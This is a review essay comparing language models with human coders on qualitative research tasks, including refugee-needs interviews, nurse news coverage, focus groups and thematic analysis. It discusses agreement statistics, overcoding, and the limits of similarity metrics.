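*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* is a large test, from June 2026, of whether models can sort refugees' accounts of what they lack. Jerome Marston and his co-authors, several of whom work for the data-collection platform KoboToolbox, thought it wrong to reuse real refugees' interviews to test software, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 150 spoken-style answers in English to a question about which needs aid had not met in a camp. They specified a main need, any competing needs and a manner of speaking for each answer, and included many indirect and rambling answers.

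The codebook had nine codes, including food, medical treatment, physical safety and "inclusivity", which covers discrimination and exclusion. Two experienced coders independently chose one main code for each transcript. They disagreed on eight transcripts (5.3%), which a lead researcher settled. Over three days in April 2026, the team ran 46 configurations of 20 models with the same codebook. Each configuration coded every transcript seven times, and its most frequent answer for each transcript became the final code.

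Thirty-two model configurations reached an alpha of 0.80 against the final codes. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro on a medium reasoning setting, reached 0.922, compared with 0.938 between the two human coders. This comparison slightly favours the models, because the human figure compares two people working separately, while each model's figure compares it with the codes those people finally agreed on. If the lead researcher sided with each coder on four of the eight disputed transcripts, each coder matched the final codes about 97% of the time, against 92.6% for Gemini, which is still a small gap. Marston and colleagues point out that programme staff who code such material under time pressure, with no training in the codebook, would probably do worse than either.

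At the other end, Mistral Large 3 had an alpha of 0.169 and changed its code for a third of the transcripts over seven runs. When the strongest models missed the main need, they usually chose another need that the speaker had presented as important. In Gemini's case, 0.9% of answers had no basis in the transcript, compared with 44.7% of Mistral's.

Many models have a setting that makes them generate intermediate working, called reasoning, before they answer. Switching it on raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's alpha from 0.651 to 0.838 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.606 to 0.815. Marston and colleagues put the benefit at 10 to 15 points on their "relevance score", which gives full credit for the main need, half for an important secondary one and very little for a passing mention. Their full results suggest that mainly weaker models gain this much, since Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4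 gained only two to four points.

GPT-5.4's score rose from 92.2% with no reasoning to 95.2% on the low setting, then fell with each higher setting, to 92.6% on the highest. Over the same range, it chose a secondary need more often, in 12.2% of answers, up from 9.1%. A researcher who pays for the highest setting may therefore get slightly worse coding than on the low one.

### Needs that speakers imply or the codebook omits

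Marston and colleagues also examined how the best configuration of each of 14 models coded the transcripts that would matter most to an aid worker. In 36 of them, the speaker implied the main need or mentioned it only while talking about something else. Four models coded more than 75% of these correctly, which the researchers call a strength, and another four coded less than 65% correctly. The 75% threshold is low, because a model could exceed it and still miss almost a quarter of the needs that people did not state outright.

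Nineteen transcripts described discrimination. When a clinic turns someone away because of who they are, the correct code in the codebook is "inclusivity" rather than "medical treatment", because more medicine would not help. At least six models coded more than 91% of these transcripts correctly, but six others fell below 80%, usually because they coded the service that the person had been refused. Only about three transcripts separate these two levels, so the ranking of individual models means little. The mistake itself is more worrying, because it would turn a report of unfair treatment into a request for supplies.

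In 40 transcripts, the main need fell outside the named categories, so the right code was "other". No model scored above 91% on these, and models tended to pick the nearest named category instead. The two people also disagreed most over "inclusivity" and "other", which suggests that the codes themselves cause part of the difficulty.

At least 13 of the 14 models made disproportionately many errors on physical safety. Marston and colleagues think this is because people tend to say plainly that they are hungry but talk about danger, discrimination and money indirectly. This is plausible for danger, but at least ten models also had trouble with water and sanitation, which are among the most concrete needs. Some errors looked more like reactions to a keyword. In several cases, models coded a transcript as "education" because it mentioned children, although the speaker was not talking about learning.

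There are several reasons to be cautious about the results. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the language models tested, wrote the transcripts from a plan that specified the main need, whereas real interviews aren't planned around one correct answer. All the text was in English. KoboToolbox also has an interest in the result because it builds a tool for coding with AI. The team disclosed this interest, kept the human coders away from the prompts and published the results for all 46 configurations, including the bad ones.

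For qualitative researchers, the most important restriction is that each transcript received exactly one main code. The models therefore could not apply too many codes, and they did not have to identify where a relevant passage began and ended. Most interview coding involves both problems.

### Overcoding

In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026), Van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues compared human and model coding of 31 articles about nurses from *De Limburger*. The codebook had ten codes, and coders could apply as many as seemed to fit to any passage. Two researchers who had developed the codebook together coded the articles independently, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.703. In October and November 2025, the team gave the same task to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their ordinary chat websites. The models' agreement with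 the primary researcher was lower, with an alpha of 0.487 for GPT-5 and 0.507 for Gemini. Both models also applied codes more often: GPT-5 did so 181 times and Gemini 183 times, compared with 138 in the human coding.

Van den Berkmortel and colleagues suggest that models code for presence, marking any sentence in which a concept appears, while people code for significance, asking whether the concept matters to the story. Both models applied "Nurses are (emotionally) exhausted" to a sentence saying that isolating patients put extra strain on staff. The sentence does mention strain, but a human reader might think the article was about something else. In the invented discharge interview, a model coding for presence would record that the patient received a leaflet. An analyst might leave the leaflet uncoded, because the patient mentions it only while leading up to the question she didn't ask.

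The explanation is attractive, but the counts for individual codes fit it only partly.

| Code | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses are (emotionally) exhausted | 38 | 27 | 16 |
| Better internal conditions | 28 | 29 | 11 |
| Discrepancy between society and health care workers | 14 | 25 | 12 |
| Problem-solving | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| The great resignation | 19 | 14 | 20 |
| The other five codes together | 62 | 65 | 54 |
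| Total | 181 | 183 | 138 |

The first two codes account for nearly all of GPT-5's surplus and about two-thirds of Gemini's. Without them, the totals are 115 for GPT-5, 127 for Gemini and 111 for people, though similar totals do not mean that the coders marked the same passages. Both models applied "Problem-solving" and "The great resignation" less often than people did. This pattern suggests that the surplus comes more from trouble with particular definitions than from a general habit of coding whatever the articles mentioned, which should produce a surplus in most codes.

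Some of the errors were not literal readings. A hospital spokesperson said that processing the paperwork would be "all hands on deck", and both models coded this as nurses' exhaustion. Both also coded a remark that the hospital followed a certain policy as "Better internal conditions", although the context made clear that nothing had improved. Neither sentence contains the concept assigned to it, so a coder checking only whether the concept was present should have left both blank.

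Van den Berkmortel and colleagues also offer a more mundane explanation, that people and models divided the text differently. A person might mark three consecutive sentences as one passage where a model marks each separately. This would raise the model's count and lower alpha without any disagreement about meaning. Merging neighbouring passages that carry the same code and then counting again would be a fairly easy way to tell the two explanations apart.

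The researcher's instructions also affect how much a model codes. In a pilot, GPT-5 applied a code about support for nurses to people in hospitality. The team tightened the definitions, added examples and supplied the articles one at a time. When GPT-5 still coded too freely, they told it that not every sentence needed a code and discarded anything it had rated below 0.80 for confidence, which left the 181 applications. Gemini did not receive that reminder, so the two models' totals are not strictly comparable.

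The human figure of 0.703 comes from coders who had spent the earlier part of the project discussing discrepancies and agreeing on labels, so not every pair of people would achieve it with this codebook. The models had only the written definitions.

### When a mention is not enough

Studies of models' coding errors provide better evidence that models confuse mentioning something with meaning it. Lee, Kirkland and colleagues (2025), in *A thematic analysis of what Australians state would change their minds*, used GPT-4o to code 4,857 survey answers about what might change people's views on climate change. The task was close to ideal for a model because the answers were short, all of them responded to one question, and the codebook had only six categories, such as "Nothing", "Unsure" and "Trusted sources". Across the five main categories, GPT-4o's agreement with each of two human coders ranged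 from an AC1 of 0.86 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 between the two people.

Agreement was almost perfect on "Unsure" and weakest on "Action" and "Evidence and information". The "Action" code was for respondents who said that action by governments, companies or the public would change their minds. GPT-4o also applied it to one who wrote that everyone should be mindful of what they buy, to keep waste out of the environment. That respondent called for action but didn't say it would change their mind. The figures for the human coders may be slightly too high, because the two coders had already used 322 of the 400 test answers to build the codebook.

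An audit in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) found the same fault in a different setting. For each code, one of the paper's authors read 60 passages that a model had marked as positive and sorted the mistakes into two groups. In the first group, the passage discussed a criterion without using it to judge anything. In the second, the model broke the code's definition, often by ignoring an explicit instruction about when not to apply the code. For example, it counted passages that "merely mentioned" a mentor's perspective, although the codebook told coders not to. Writing an exclusion into the codebook therefore does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

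Even so, not all language models overcode. In the study of teachers' messages by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o found only 27% of the codes that human coders had applied, and only half of the codes it used matched theirs, so it must have applied roughly half as many codes as they did. With the same prompt and 72 codes, Claude Opus 4.8 applied about a fifth more codes than the human coders, and Gemini 3.5 Flash applied about the same number.

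Models can also overuse some codes and underuse others. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), models and experts applied error codes to software material. The models assigned most codes more freely than the experts did, but they used "Late Termination" very rarely and were usually right when they did. They did best with the more concrete codes.

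Editing a code's definition can shift a model's coding in the intended direction. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a model overused a fallback code called "Descriptive". It found 82% of the passages that deserved the code, but only 59% of the passages it marked were correct. After the researchers narrowed the definition, the model wrongly applied the code less often on new text but missed more genuine cases. F1 for "Descriptive" fell slightly, from 0.623 to 0.605, so the revision would have seemed to fail if the team had checked only that code. But the average over all the codes rose from 0.651 to 0.679, because fewer passages that belonged elsewhere ended up in the fallback.

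### Easy and hard codes in one project

Differences in results between studies could come from the model, the material or the codes. Wen, Clough and colleagues (2025) largely avoid this problem in *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis* by testing several kinds of code on the same excerpts. They worked with Tearfund, a British Christian charity that collects evaluations of its projects and codes them for what changed in people's lives. An expert at the charity had already picked out and coded 162 excerpts from ten reports. GPT-4o assigned each of these excerpts one or more themes and classified whether it described positive, negative or no change and whether it offered evidence of impact.

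| Judgement | Kappa, GPT-4o | Kappa, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, negative or no change | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Theme | 0.61 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Evidence of impact | −0.08 to −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.01 |

The larger model was better at assigning themes but not at judging evidence of impact, where both models did worst and neither did better than chance. Raw agreement could still have been high if nearly all the excerpts received the same label, but Wen and colleagues do not give the counts needed to check this. Their discussions with staff point to a more basic problem. Evaluators had used different methods, so the reports had no uniform standard of evidence for the model to apply. Unlike the expert, the model could not draw on experience of such reports.

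This helps explain why some codes are harder to apply than others. The excerpt usually shows whether a change was good or bad, and most readers would agree. To assign a theme, the coder must choose among many definitions, some of which overlap. Judging evidence of impact requires knowing how the evaluator gathered the information and what the charity accepts as proof, and the excerpt probably includes neither. "Inclusivity" in the refugee study was hard for a related reason. The text mentioned the missing medical treatment, but a coder had to infer that something else had caused it.

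Coding was also much harder in the Tearfund study when the model had to find the passages itself. Given whole reports, GPT-4o found 53% of the excerpts the expert had chosen, and only 41% of the excerpts it selected matched one of the expert's. Some of the mismatch may come from repetition, because evaluators often make a point several times and the charity's coder normally records it once. Staff who reviewed GPT-4o's work on two new reports judged 17 of its 42 excerpts irrelevant. That is a smaller share than the 41% match rate suggests, though it comes from different reports.

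The expert who reviewed the work objected that someone would have to read everything GPT-4o had selected and remove the irrelevant material, which would use up much of the time saved. The expert did not think that GPT-4o had missed many relevant excerpts. The study relied on one expert's coding, so it cannot show how often a second person at Tearfund would have made the same selections.

### What predicts a model's accuracy

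Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, looked for features of a codebook and its data that would predict when models have trouble applying it. They chose five codes from each of four human-coded datasets, which covered classroom dialogue, human-rights judgments, medical abstracts and people's comments on music. Two copies of GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, first coded each excerpt separately, marking the code as present, absent or undecidable and giving a reason. The copies then debated the excerpts they had coded differently for up to three rounds. When they agreed, they wrote a rule for similar cases. Finally, both copies recoded everything with the discussion and the new rules in the prompt.

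Accuracy varied widely between codes, with F1 scores from 0.31 to 0.89 and an average of 0.68. It was higher when the code's definition was short and used varied wording. Kim and Mitchell give a contrasting pair of definitions. The one for "Person" lists relatives, friends, bereavement and being alone, while the one for "Negative Evaluations" is only that the respondent makes a negative evaluation, which repeats the label without explaining it. Accuracy was also higher when excerpts were short and kept to one subject, and when the codebook and the data used similarly technical language. A hospital codebook with terms like "unmet information needs" may therefore work better on clinicians' notes than on a patient's remark that a daughter "looked it all up".

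These are correlations across only 20 codes, so they are a weak basis for rewriting a codebook. Difficult ideas often need long definitions. In the human-rights data, the definition of torture is one sentence and the definition of a fair trial is several paragraphs, but cutting the fair trial definition to one sentence would probably not make it easier to apply. Kim and Mitchell tried to adjust for difficulty by measuring how specialised and ambiguous the words were, but simple words can still express a difficult idea.

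*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested one model on 60 mathematics-education transcripts, found that shorter transcripts usually led to more exact matches with human coding, but the pattern sometimes reversed for a code called "Covariance", apparently because the evidence was spread across the conversation. The study also found that asking the model to reason step by step could reduce agreement if the researchers had not yet refined the instructions. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a clear rule, but it cannot supply a distinction that the researchers have not made.

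### Why unresolved disagreement is informative

When the two copies in Kim and Mitchell's study disagreed about an excerpt, or one of them answered "undecidable", accuracy averaged only 0.60. Surprisingly, though, the codes that produced longer debates, with fewer conflicts resolved, had higher accuracy once the copies recoded the data with those debates in the prompt. Accuracy tended to be lower even for codes where the copies had resolved a larger share of conflicts correctly.

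Kim and Mitchell's explanation is that arguing over a borderline case clarifies the limits of a code. In one example, the copies could not agree whether "what about negative harmony" was a genuine question or a suggestion, but their argument set out what would count as each. When one copy quickly accepted the other's view, the discussion was less useful for coding the next case. Some of these quick agreements settled on the wrong code when the text was still ambiguous.

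Another possible explanation is that an easy code leaves only a few borderline cases to argue about, which two copies of a model cannot settle. Such a code would have both persistent disagreements and high accuracy, even if the disagreements did not cause the accuracy. Kim and Mitchell observed the debates as they arose and did not vary how much each code was debated, so their results cannot rule this out.

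Under either explanation, an unresolved case is worth a researcher's time. A person who knows the purpose of the study could settle the question about "negative harmony" by adding one sentence to the codebook. But copies of one model do not disagree often enough to reveal many of their mistakes. Kappa between them was above 0.85 for every code, even those with very low F1, so both copies must have made many of the same mistakes. A researcher who read only the disputed excerpts would miss these.

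### Tests of newer models

Most of these results come from models weaker than the current ones. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, September 2026) appears to be the published comparison with the most recent model coders. Its six included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They coded conversations in which a scripted user pressed an AI system to accept a falsehood, write something dishonest or endorse a bad plan. These are not interviews, but the codebook came from a person's close reading of 40 transcripts, and the codes required judgement about how the system had behaved.

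The model coders' simplest judgement was whether the system had held its position or given in. On 198 new transcripts, their labels agreed with Parikh's at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 when they used rules written before the codebook. The models were the same, so the improvement came from the reading and revision that went into the codebook.

Another 17 codes described how a system held firm or gave in. Parikh spent about 45 minutes working through an example with two student assistants, and then all three applied the codes to 50 transcripts. Alpha was 0.46 among the three people and 0.66 among the six models. The models agreed with each other more than people with a fairly typical amount of training did, which suggests that the Dutch researchers reached 0.703 because they had worked together for a long time.

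Agreement still varied greatly from code to code. Against Parikh's final coding, kappa was 0.87 for holding firm with a warning and 0.21 for holding firm with an explanation. A warning is fairly easy to recognise, but almost any reply to a persistent user explains something, so coders probably differed over how much explanation was enough. Even the kappa of 0.87 needs care, because Parikh had revised his coding after seeing where the models disagreed with the people. He accepted 113 additional marks in the three human codings, and at least three models had already proposed 112 of them.

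Parikh also asked three other recent models to read the codebook and predict which codes two readers would apply consistently. Their rankings correlated only weakly with the agreement people reached (0.28), which could easily be chance. The human coders differed from one another almost as much in which codes they found difficult. Until someone has coded real transcripts, neither the definitions nor a model's predictions from them seem to be a good guide to which codes will cause trouble.

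## Developing codes and themes from transcripts

Inductive coding requires a model to pick out the passages that matter, label them and group them without a list of things to look for. Two competent people coding the same interview will usually produce different codes, so there is no obvious answer to test a model against. Most studies use one human analysis as the standard anyway. Their results range from a model whose codes were unreasonable more than 40% of the time to two models whose findings the researchers called "almost identical" to their own.

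### One focus group coded in two ways

Hill and colleagues had the same two human analysts and three AI systems do both kinds of coding on one transcript. The systems were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, and QualiGPT, a set of prompts that runs on ChatGPT. The human analysts worked blind and did not know the background of the study. The transcript came from a two-hour focus group in July 2025, in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool for recommending physical activity. Focus groups are harder to code than interviews because participants finish and contradict one another's remarks.

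In the deductive part, the two people averaged a kappa of 0.34 against the expert panel, as did the three systems. The two people's scores were far apart, at 0.25 and 0.42, and all three systems fell between them. Members of the panel had agreed with each other at 0.93 before they settled their differences, but the second member was reviewing the first one's coding, which probably raised their agreement. The two people, whose agreement with the panel was much lower, had only the codebook and the text.

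All three systems also passed a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the established one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The margin was 0.03 on AC1. This was easy to meet because the codes were so rare that a program applying none of them would have matched the human average of 0.92.

The results for single codes are more informative, although each code applied to only about ten segments. The systems averaged a kappa of 0.50 on how people and AI interact in healthcare, compared with 0.11 for the people. The people did better on privacy, at 0.64 against 0.45. Both groups were close to chance on patients' involvement in designing the tool.

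The panel developed 14 codes for the inductive part. A researcher then scored every other analysis from 1 to 5 on how closely it matched each code.

| Analysis | Mean score | Weakest match with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Human analyst 1 | 3.64 | Lack of personalisation in the NHS (2) |
| Human analyst 2 | 4.07 | Scepticism of medical experts (2) |
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.07 | Need for human and social interaction (2) |
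| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.64 | Continuity and fragmentation of care (1) |
| QualiGPT | 3.93 | Harm from generic advice (1) |

Only ChatGPT-5 met the margin, which was half a point below the human average. The results don't show that the other two systems did worse than people. Claude's mean is identical to the first analyst's, and QualiGPT's is slightly above the average of the two people. They failed because 14 scores are too few to rule out a shortfall of half a point, and the first analyst would probably have failed too. The low scores for single codes are more informative. The panel thought fragmented care was prominent in the discussion, but Claude's analysis mostly left it out.

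The analyses also framed participants' comments differently. The two human analysts wrote codes about how one person treats another, such as "personable approach" and "patients as individuals". The systems tended to treat the same complaints as faults in service design, and linked bad experiences to outdated systems, training and guidance. One participant asked about the tool, "For fluctuating conditions, can it change like that?" The systems readily turned this into a need for flexible, adaptive programmes, while only one of the analysts gave it a distinct code. All three systems scored 5 on the panel's code for flexibility, and both analysts scored 3.

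Hill and colleagues think the people showed more insight than the systems into peer support, where much of the meaning was implied. The scores for that code barely reflect this difference, since the people received 3 and 5 and the systems 4, 4 and 3. The scale measured closeness to the panel's code, so it may not have measured depth of insight.

A system-level reading was not obviously wrong here, because the organisers had invited these people to comment on a design. The same reading would be more harmful in the invented discharge interviews. It could turn "She had six people waiting, you could see that" into "inadequate staffing at discharge", which is probably true but leaves out the patient's consideration for the nurse.

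Hill and colleagues also checked the 168 passages that the systems cited as evidence for their inductive codes. Two of them, both from QualiGPT, did not support the code or did not match the transcript, an average rate of 1.2%. Counting every kind of error raises the average to 12.4%. Two-thirds of these errors were passages spoken by facilitators, which were clearly labelled in the transcript and which the systems had been told not to code. Such errors matter because a report could present a facilitator's question as a patient's opinion. The study gives no error rate for the human analysts' quotations, so it cannot show whether 12.4% is unusually high.

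One transcript is limited evidence, and its topic probably suited the systems. People have written a great deal about AI in healthcare, so a model can produce plausible codes for such a discussion partly by drawing on familiar phrases. Hill and colleagues expect models to do worse on subjects that are more emotional, more local or less often written about.

### First drafts and finished codebooks

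*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026), from the University of Cincinnati, reports the least favourable result. Four second-year medical students spent an hour discussing software that simulates patients. Three other medical students, who knew the software but were new to qualitative coding, developed a codebook of 49 codes from the transcript. GPT-4o then coded the same transcript without seeing their codebook and produced 137 codes. Two of the three student coders judged that 31% of these agreed with the human codebook, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were not reasonable, meaning that the text did not support them or that they made no sense. The model also missed 21 of the 49 human codes.

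Part of the 42% may come from the instructions. The researchers asked GPT-4o for one to three codes for each of 48 excerpts, and it produced close to the maximum of 144. The excerpts ranged from 2 to 400 words. A person would leave a two-word reply uncoded, but the prompt required at least one code for every excerpt.

The study also compared a finished human codebook with GPT-4o's first pass of 137 codes. Three people had produced the human codebook by coding separately, arguing, merging overlapping codes and writing definitions. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to group and refine its codes too, but it rephrased the source text and attached nonsensical examples, so they went back to the initial ones. Their own first passes presumably contained codes they later dropped, and nobody counted how many of those were unreasonable. Still, a person's rejected codes are usually redundant or dull,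 and it would be surprising if two-fifths of them had no basis in the transcript.

GPT-4o missed most of the codes about the clinical skills that students had practised, and most of those contrasting the software with a real clinic. It was much better at finding features that the students wanted added. As in the focus group on physical activity, it picked up requests about a product more readily than people's accounts of using it.

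The same model did far better when given the human codebook. Its average kappa was 0.71, and it found 94 of the 122 places where the coders had applied a code. The coders had written the codebook from this same transcript, which must have helped. Even so, the contrast suggests that GPT-4o could recognise most of these ideas once someone had named them, but had more trouble deciding which ideas to name. The human coding was not flawless either. When the coders reread long passages that the model had marked as "excitement", they agreed that many did sound excited.

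### Blind judges and polished wording

In a blind comparison, evaluators preferred a model's codes to human codes more often than not. Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, used 15 interviews about what affects software engineers' well-being, which two experienced researchers had already coded. Four evaluators saw human and model codes side by side for 24 passages and chose the set that better captured the meaning and answered the research question. They chose the model's codes 58 times out of 95 (61%). The evaluators are co-authors of the paper, but they took no part in designing the study or writing the prompts.

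One of the four evaluators accounts for most of the model's margin, having chosen its codes 20 times out of 23. The other three chose them in 38 of 72 cases, or 53%. By majority vote, the model's codes won for 12 passages and the human codes for 6, with 6 ties. The evaluators probably found the two sets about equally good, though one of them strongly preferred the model's style.

When an interviewer asked how the company promoted diversity, one engineer answered, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One set of codes labelled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The second is clearly better, because the first names the subject without recording what the engineer said about it. The second is probably also the model's, since the prompt asked for codes that begin with a verb ending in "-ing". Martinez Montes and colleagues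 suspect that readability and polish explain much of the preference for the model's codes. The human codes were often longer and less uniform, which can make them seem less precise even when they are closer to what the participant meant.

The evaluators then scored another 24 sets of model codes from 1 to 4 on each item of an eight-item rubric based on Braun and Clarke's criteria. The model's average score was highest for explaining why it had chosen a passage (3.21) and lowest for balancing latent and semantic meaning (2.59), because most codes stayed close to what people had explicitly said. Some evaluators warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look strong, and that some explanations contained assumptions with no basis in the interview.

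This low score is weaker evidence of a limit in the models than it seems. The prompt included an instruction to code semantically, but also the rubric's description of excellent work, which calls for both kinds of meaning. A model that coded only semantically, as instructed, would lose marks on the rubric. The evaluators also did not score the human codes with the rubric, so nobody knows whether the original researchers would have done better than 2.59.

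Jeldtoft and Yousef did ask for latent codes, using a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, on their Danish family-history interviews. Two experts in qualitative research rated codes from the model and three human analysts without knowing which were which. For how fully the codes captured the passage, the model averaged 3.40 out of 5 and the analysts 3.13, though the model's score was within the range of the individual analysts' scores. For the quality of the written justifications, the model averaged 3.80 and the analysts 2.73, and every analyst scored lower than the model.

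These ratings cover only five interview segments, for which the model produced six codes in all. The design is still better than most because it measures how much people differ from one another and does not treat any of them as correct. The ratings also show that a small model on a local computer can produce codes that informed readers accept.

The higher marks for justification are harder to interpret. People tend to keep their justifications short because writing one for every code is tedious. A model produces full sentences with no extra effort, but they are not always accurate. In one printed example, a woman recalls working in a brewery and getting a pay rise of two kroner an hour, and says, "A good life. A wonderful life." The model coded this as a positive life experience and gave as its reason that she describes a good life and a happy family. In the translated passage, she mentions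 moving in with her husband and getting an apartment, and asks whether the questions about children come next, but she never says that the family was happy. The code is reasonable, but part of its justification came from the model rather than the passage.

### Fewer and broader themes

Grouping codes into themes seems to lose more detail than coding does. In the full test of Jeldtoft and Yousef's workflow, on 291 segments, one human analyst produced 19 themes and the model produced 10. The analyst's largest theme held 54 codes, while the model's held 148, nearly a third of the codes it sorted.

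The researchers suspect that early themes tended to absorb later codes because the model compared each code with the themes that already existed. Some of the groupings are odd. For example, a theme called "Struggles in Education" includes the codes "economic hardship" and "limited access to child healthcare", neither of which is about education. The experts rated only the codes, so their favourable scores do not apply to these themes.

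*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss of detail in an analysis of 99 interviews with healthcare workers about a virtual-reality simulation of stressful decisions. GPT-4o, accessed in August 2024, produced broad codes comparable to the human ones, but the human analysts were better at the detailed codes underneath them and at the themes. The broad codes followed from the study's five research questions, which gave the model a good indication of what they should be before it processed any transcripts.

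Parkington and colleagues also recorded when each analysis reached saturation, the point after which further interviews produce no new codes. The model reached it after 15 to 20 interviews, or 10 to 15 with access to Braun and Clarke's method, while the human analysis took 90 to 99. The interviews were the same, so if a person was still finding new codes in the ninetieth, the model's early saturation probably means that its coding had stopped picking up differences between interviews.

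Martinez Montes and colleagues tried five combinations of models for building themes, picked the most promising result and had three evaluators score its nine themes. "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary" scored well. "Supportive Organizational Infrastructure and Leadership" received the lowest possible median score both for having a central idea and for having clear boundaries, and the evaluators suggested merging it into another theme. Its title may explain the low scores, since it names an area of working life, as a topic summary does, without making a claim about it. The scores for the best themes slightly overstate the models' performance, because the evaluators never saw the four sets that the researchers had passed over.

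How a researcher gives a model the transcripts can matter as much as which model she uses. *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Bai and Finkelstein, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February and March 2026 on three sets of interviews with patients who had tried home rehabilitation systems. One set came from 17 people with lung disease, and the original researchers had developed 169 codes for it.

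| Codes from the 17 interviews | One interview at a time | All interviews at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 185 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 314 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 395 | 60 |

Gemini wrote about ten codes per conversation and GPT-5.2 about 25, regardless of what they were given. A researcher who pasted in all 17 transcripts and asked for codes would get a tidy list from either model, but couldn't tell from it how much more the same model could have found.

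### What counts as a match

Bai and Finkelstein compared the resulting themes with the original researchers' themes using cosine similarity. A program converts the text of each theme into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scores how similar two lists are, with 1 as the highest possible score. Opus 4.6's themes were the closest to the researchers' themes in nearly every setting, with average scores of 0.87 to 0.89.

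All 45 averages in the study lie between 0.84 and 0.89, so those figures are less impressive than they sound. For the lung patients, Gemini's themes scored 0.840 when it worked from 185 codes and 0.866 when it worked from ten, even though the ten codes produced only three themes against the researchers' seven. Because the score rose when most of the detail disappeared, it is a poor guide to how much of the interviews an analysis has kept. The study also didn't include a second human analysis, which would have shown what two people's analyses typically score against each other.

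People who compare themes by reading them have a different problem: they must decide how similar is similar enough. In *Using large language models for narrative analysis*, Jenner, Raidos and colleagues (2025) analysed 138 short stories by people aged 13 to 25 about social media and healthy eating. Narrative analysis groups whole stories by the kind of tale they tell, so it differs somewhat from coding passages. The human researchers first identified four narratives. The team then had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-o1 follow the same steps between June and October 2024. Two members of the team later wrote in *AI won’t replace qualitative researchers* (Times Higher Education, 2026) that the models' output was "almost identical to the human analysis". The journal article calls the findings comparable, which is easier to defend when the final labels are compared.

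| Human researchers | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility | Social Media for Good | No equivalent |
| Role models | Learning and Inspiring | Empowerment and Positive Transformation through Social Media and Community |
| Social comparison | Social Media for Bad | Overcoming Negative Impacts of Social Media on Mental Health and Body Image |
| Control | Facing temptation | Navigating Temptation and Adopting Healthy Choices |
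| No equivalent | No equivalent | Unique Narratives and Reflective Commentaries |

Although the themes in each row are similar, "Personal responsibility" was about characters who learn to choose carefully what they look at online, while Claude's counterpart was about social media as a source of recipes and encouragement. In "Control", the issue at stake when a fast-food advert appears is whether the character or the platform decides what happens next, whereas "Facing temptation" only describes the plot. Someone planning a health campaign might teach young people to be selective after reading one column, but send them recipes after reading the other.

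Some of the resemblance between the two analyses came from the study's design. The researchers gave every participant the same two story openings to complete, and in one of them a character who is trying to eat healthily sees an advert for McDonald's on Instagram. They then used prompts to ask how social media affected the character's food choices, so any competent reader would find a narrative about temptation in the results. The researchers' questions to Claude also brought the analyses closer together. They had merged two of their early groups, while Claude had kept the equivalent groups separate. When they asked Claude to explain how it would combine them, it combined them as the researchers had.

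Jenner and colleagues still judged both analyses credible and thorough, and found that the models' extra groupings made them reconsider their own. When they asked Claude for examples, it attached some extracts to the wrong participants, a serious fault they fixed by supplying the stories one at a time in a more structured format. They estimated that the GPT-o1 analysis took about 12 hours and the human one 64. However, the people who judged how well the two analyses matched had done the human analysis themselves, in partnership with Ipsos UK, the market research company that supplied the AI system.

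Ayik, Gu and colleagues' *Human vs. AI* (2026) compared four AI tools with a human analysis of data from 25 teachers on how they assess pupils who are learning in more than one language. The lead author had already developed six themes from the data. MAXQDA's AI Assist matched three of them exactly, while ChatGPT-4o, QInsights and ATLAS.ti's AI features matched one each. There were also some partial matches. None of the tools invented content, but none reached the depth of the human analysis, which had taken more than 150 hours. A commercial interest complicates the comparison, because MAXQDA, which sells one of the tools, has published a detailed summary of it.

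Three matches against one is a small difference, and the tools work in different ways. AI Assist makes suggestions that a researcher accepts, changes or rejects. If the researcher already knew the six themes, her choices could explain some of the similarity. The lead author is also a professional MAXQDA trainer, as the company's summary discloses. The findings about particular faults are more useful. ChatGPT treated one teacher's repeated mentions of a project as if several teachers had raised it, which would make one person's enthusiasm look like a shared concern. ATLAS.ti's AI generated 1,001 codes but missed a theme about teaching through several media that was clear in every other analysis.

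### Several valid readings and one reference

Better measurement would not remove a problem that all these comparisons share, which is that researchers can develop different themes from the same transcripts and have evidence for each. Suppose one researcher reads the invented discharge interviews and develops the theme "patients ration their claims on busy staff", while another develops "families finish the work of discharge at home". The patient who said "I said no" supports both themes, the first through the queue and the second through her daughter's search. If a study used the first researcher's themes as the reference, a model that proposed the second theme would score badly, and so would the second researcher.

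Resemblance can also overstate agreement. A model that returned "communication with nurses" would probably count as a partial match with the first theme because the subject is the same, even though it missed the point that patients hold back on purpose. The score therefore shows how much two analyses overlap, but not which one a reader should prefer.

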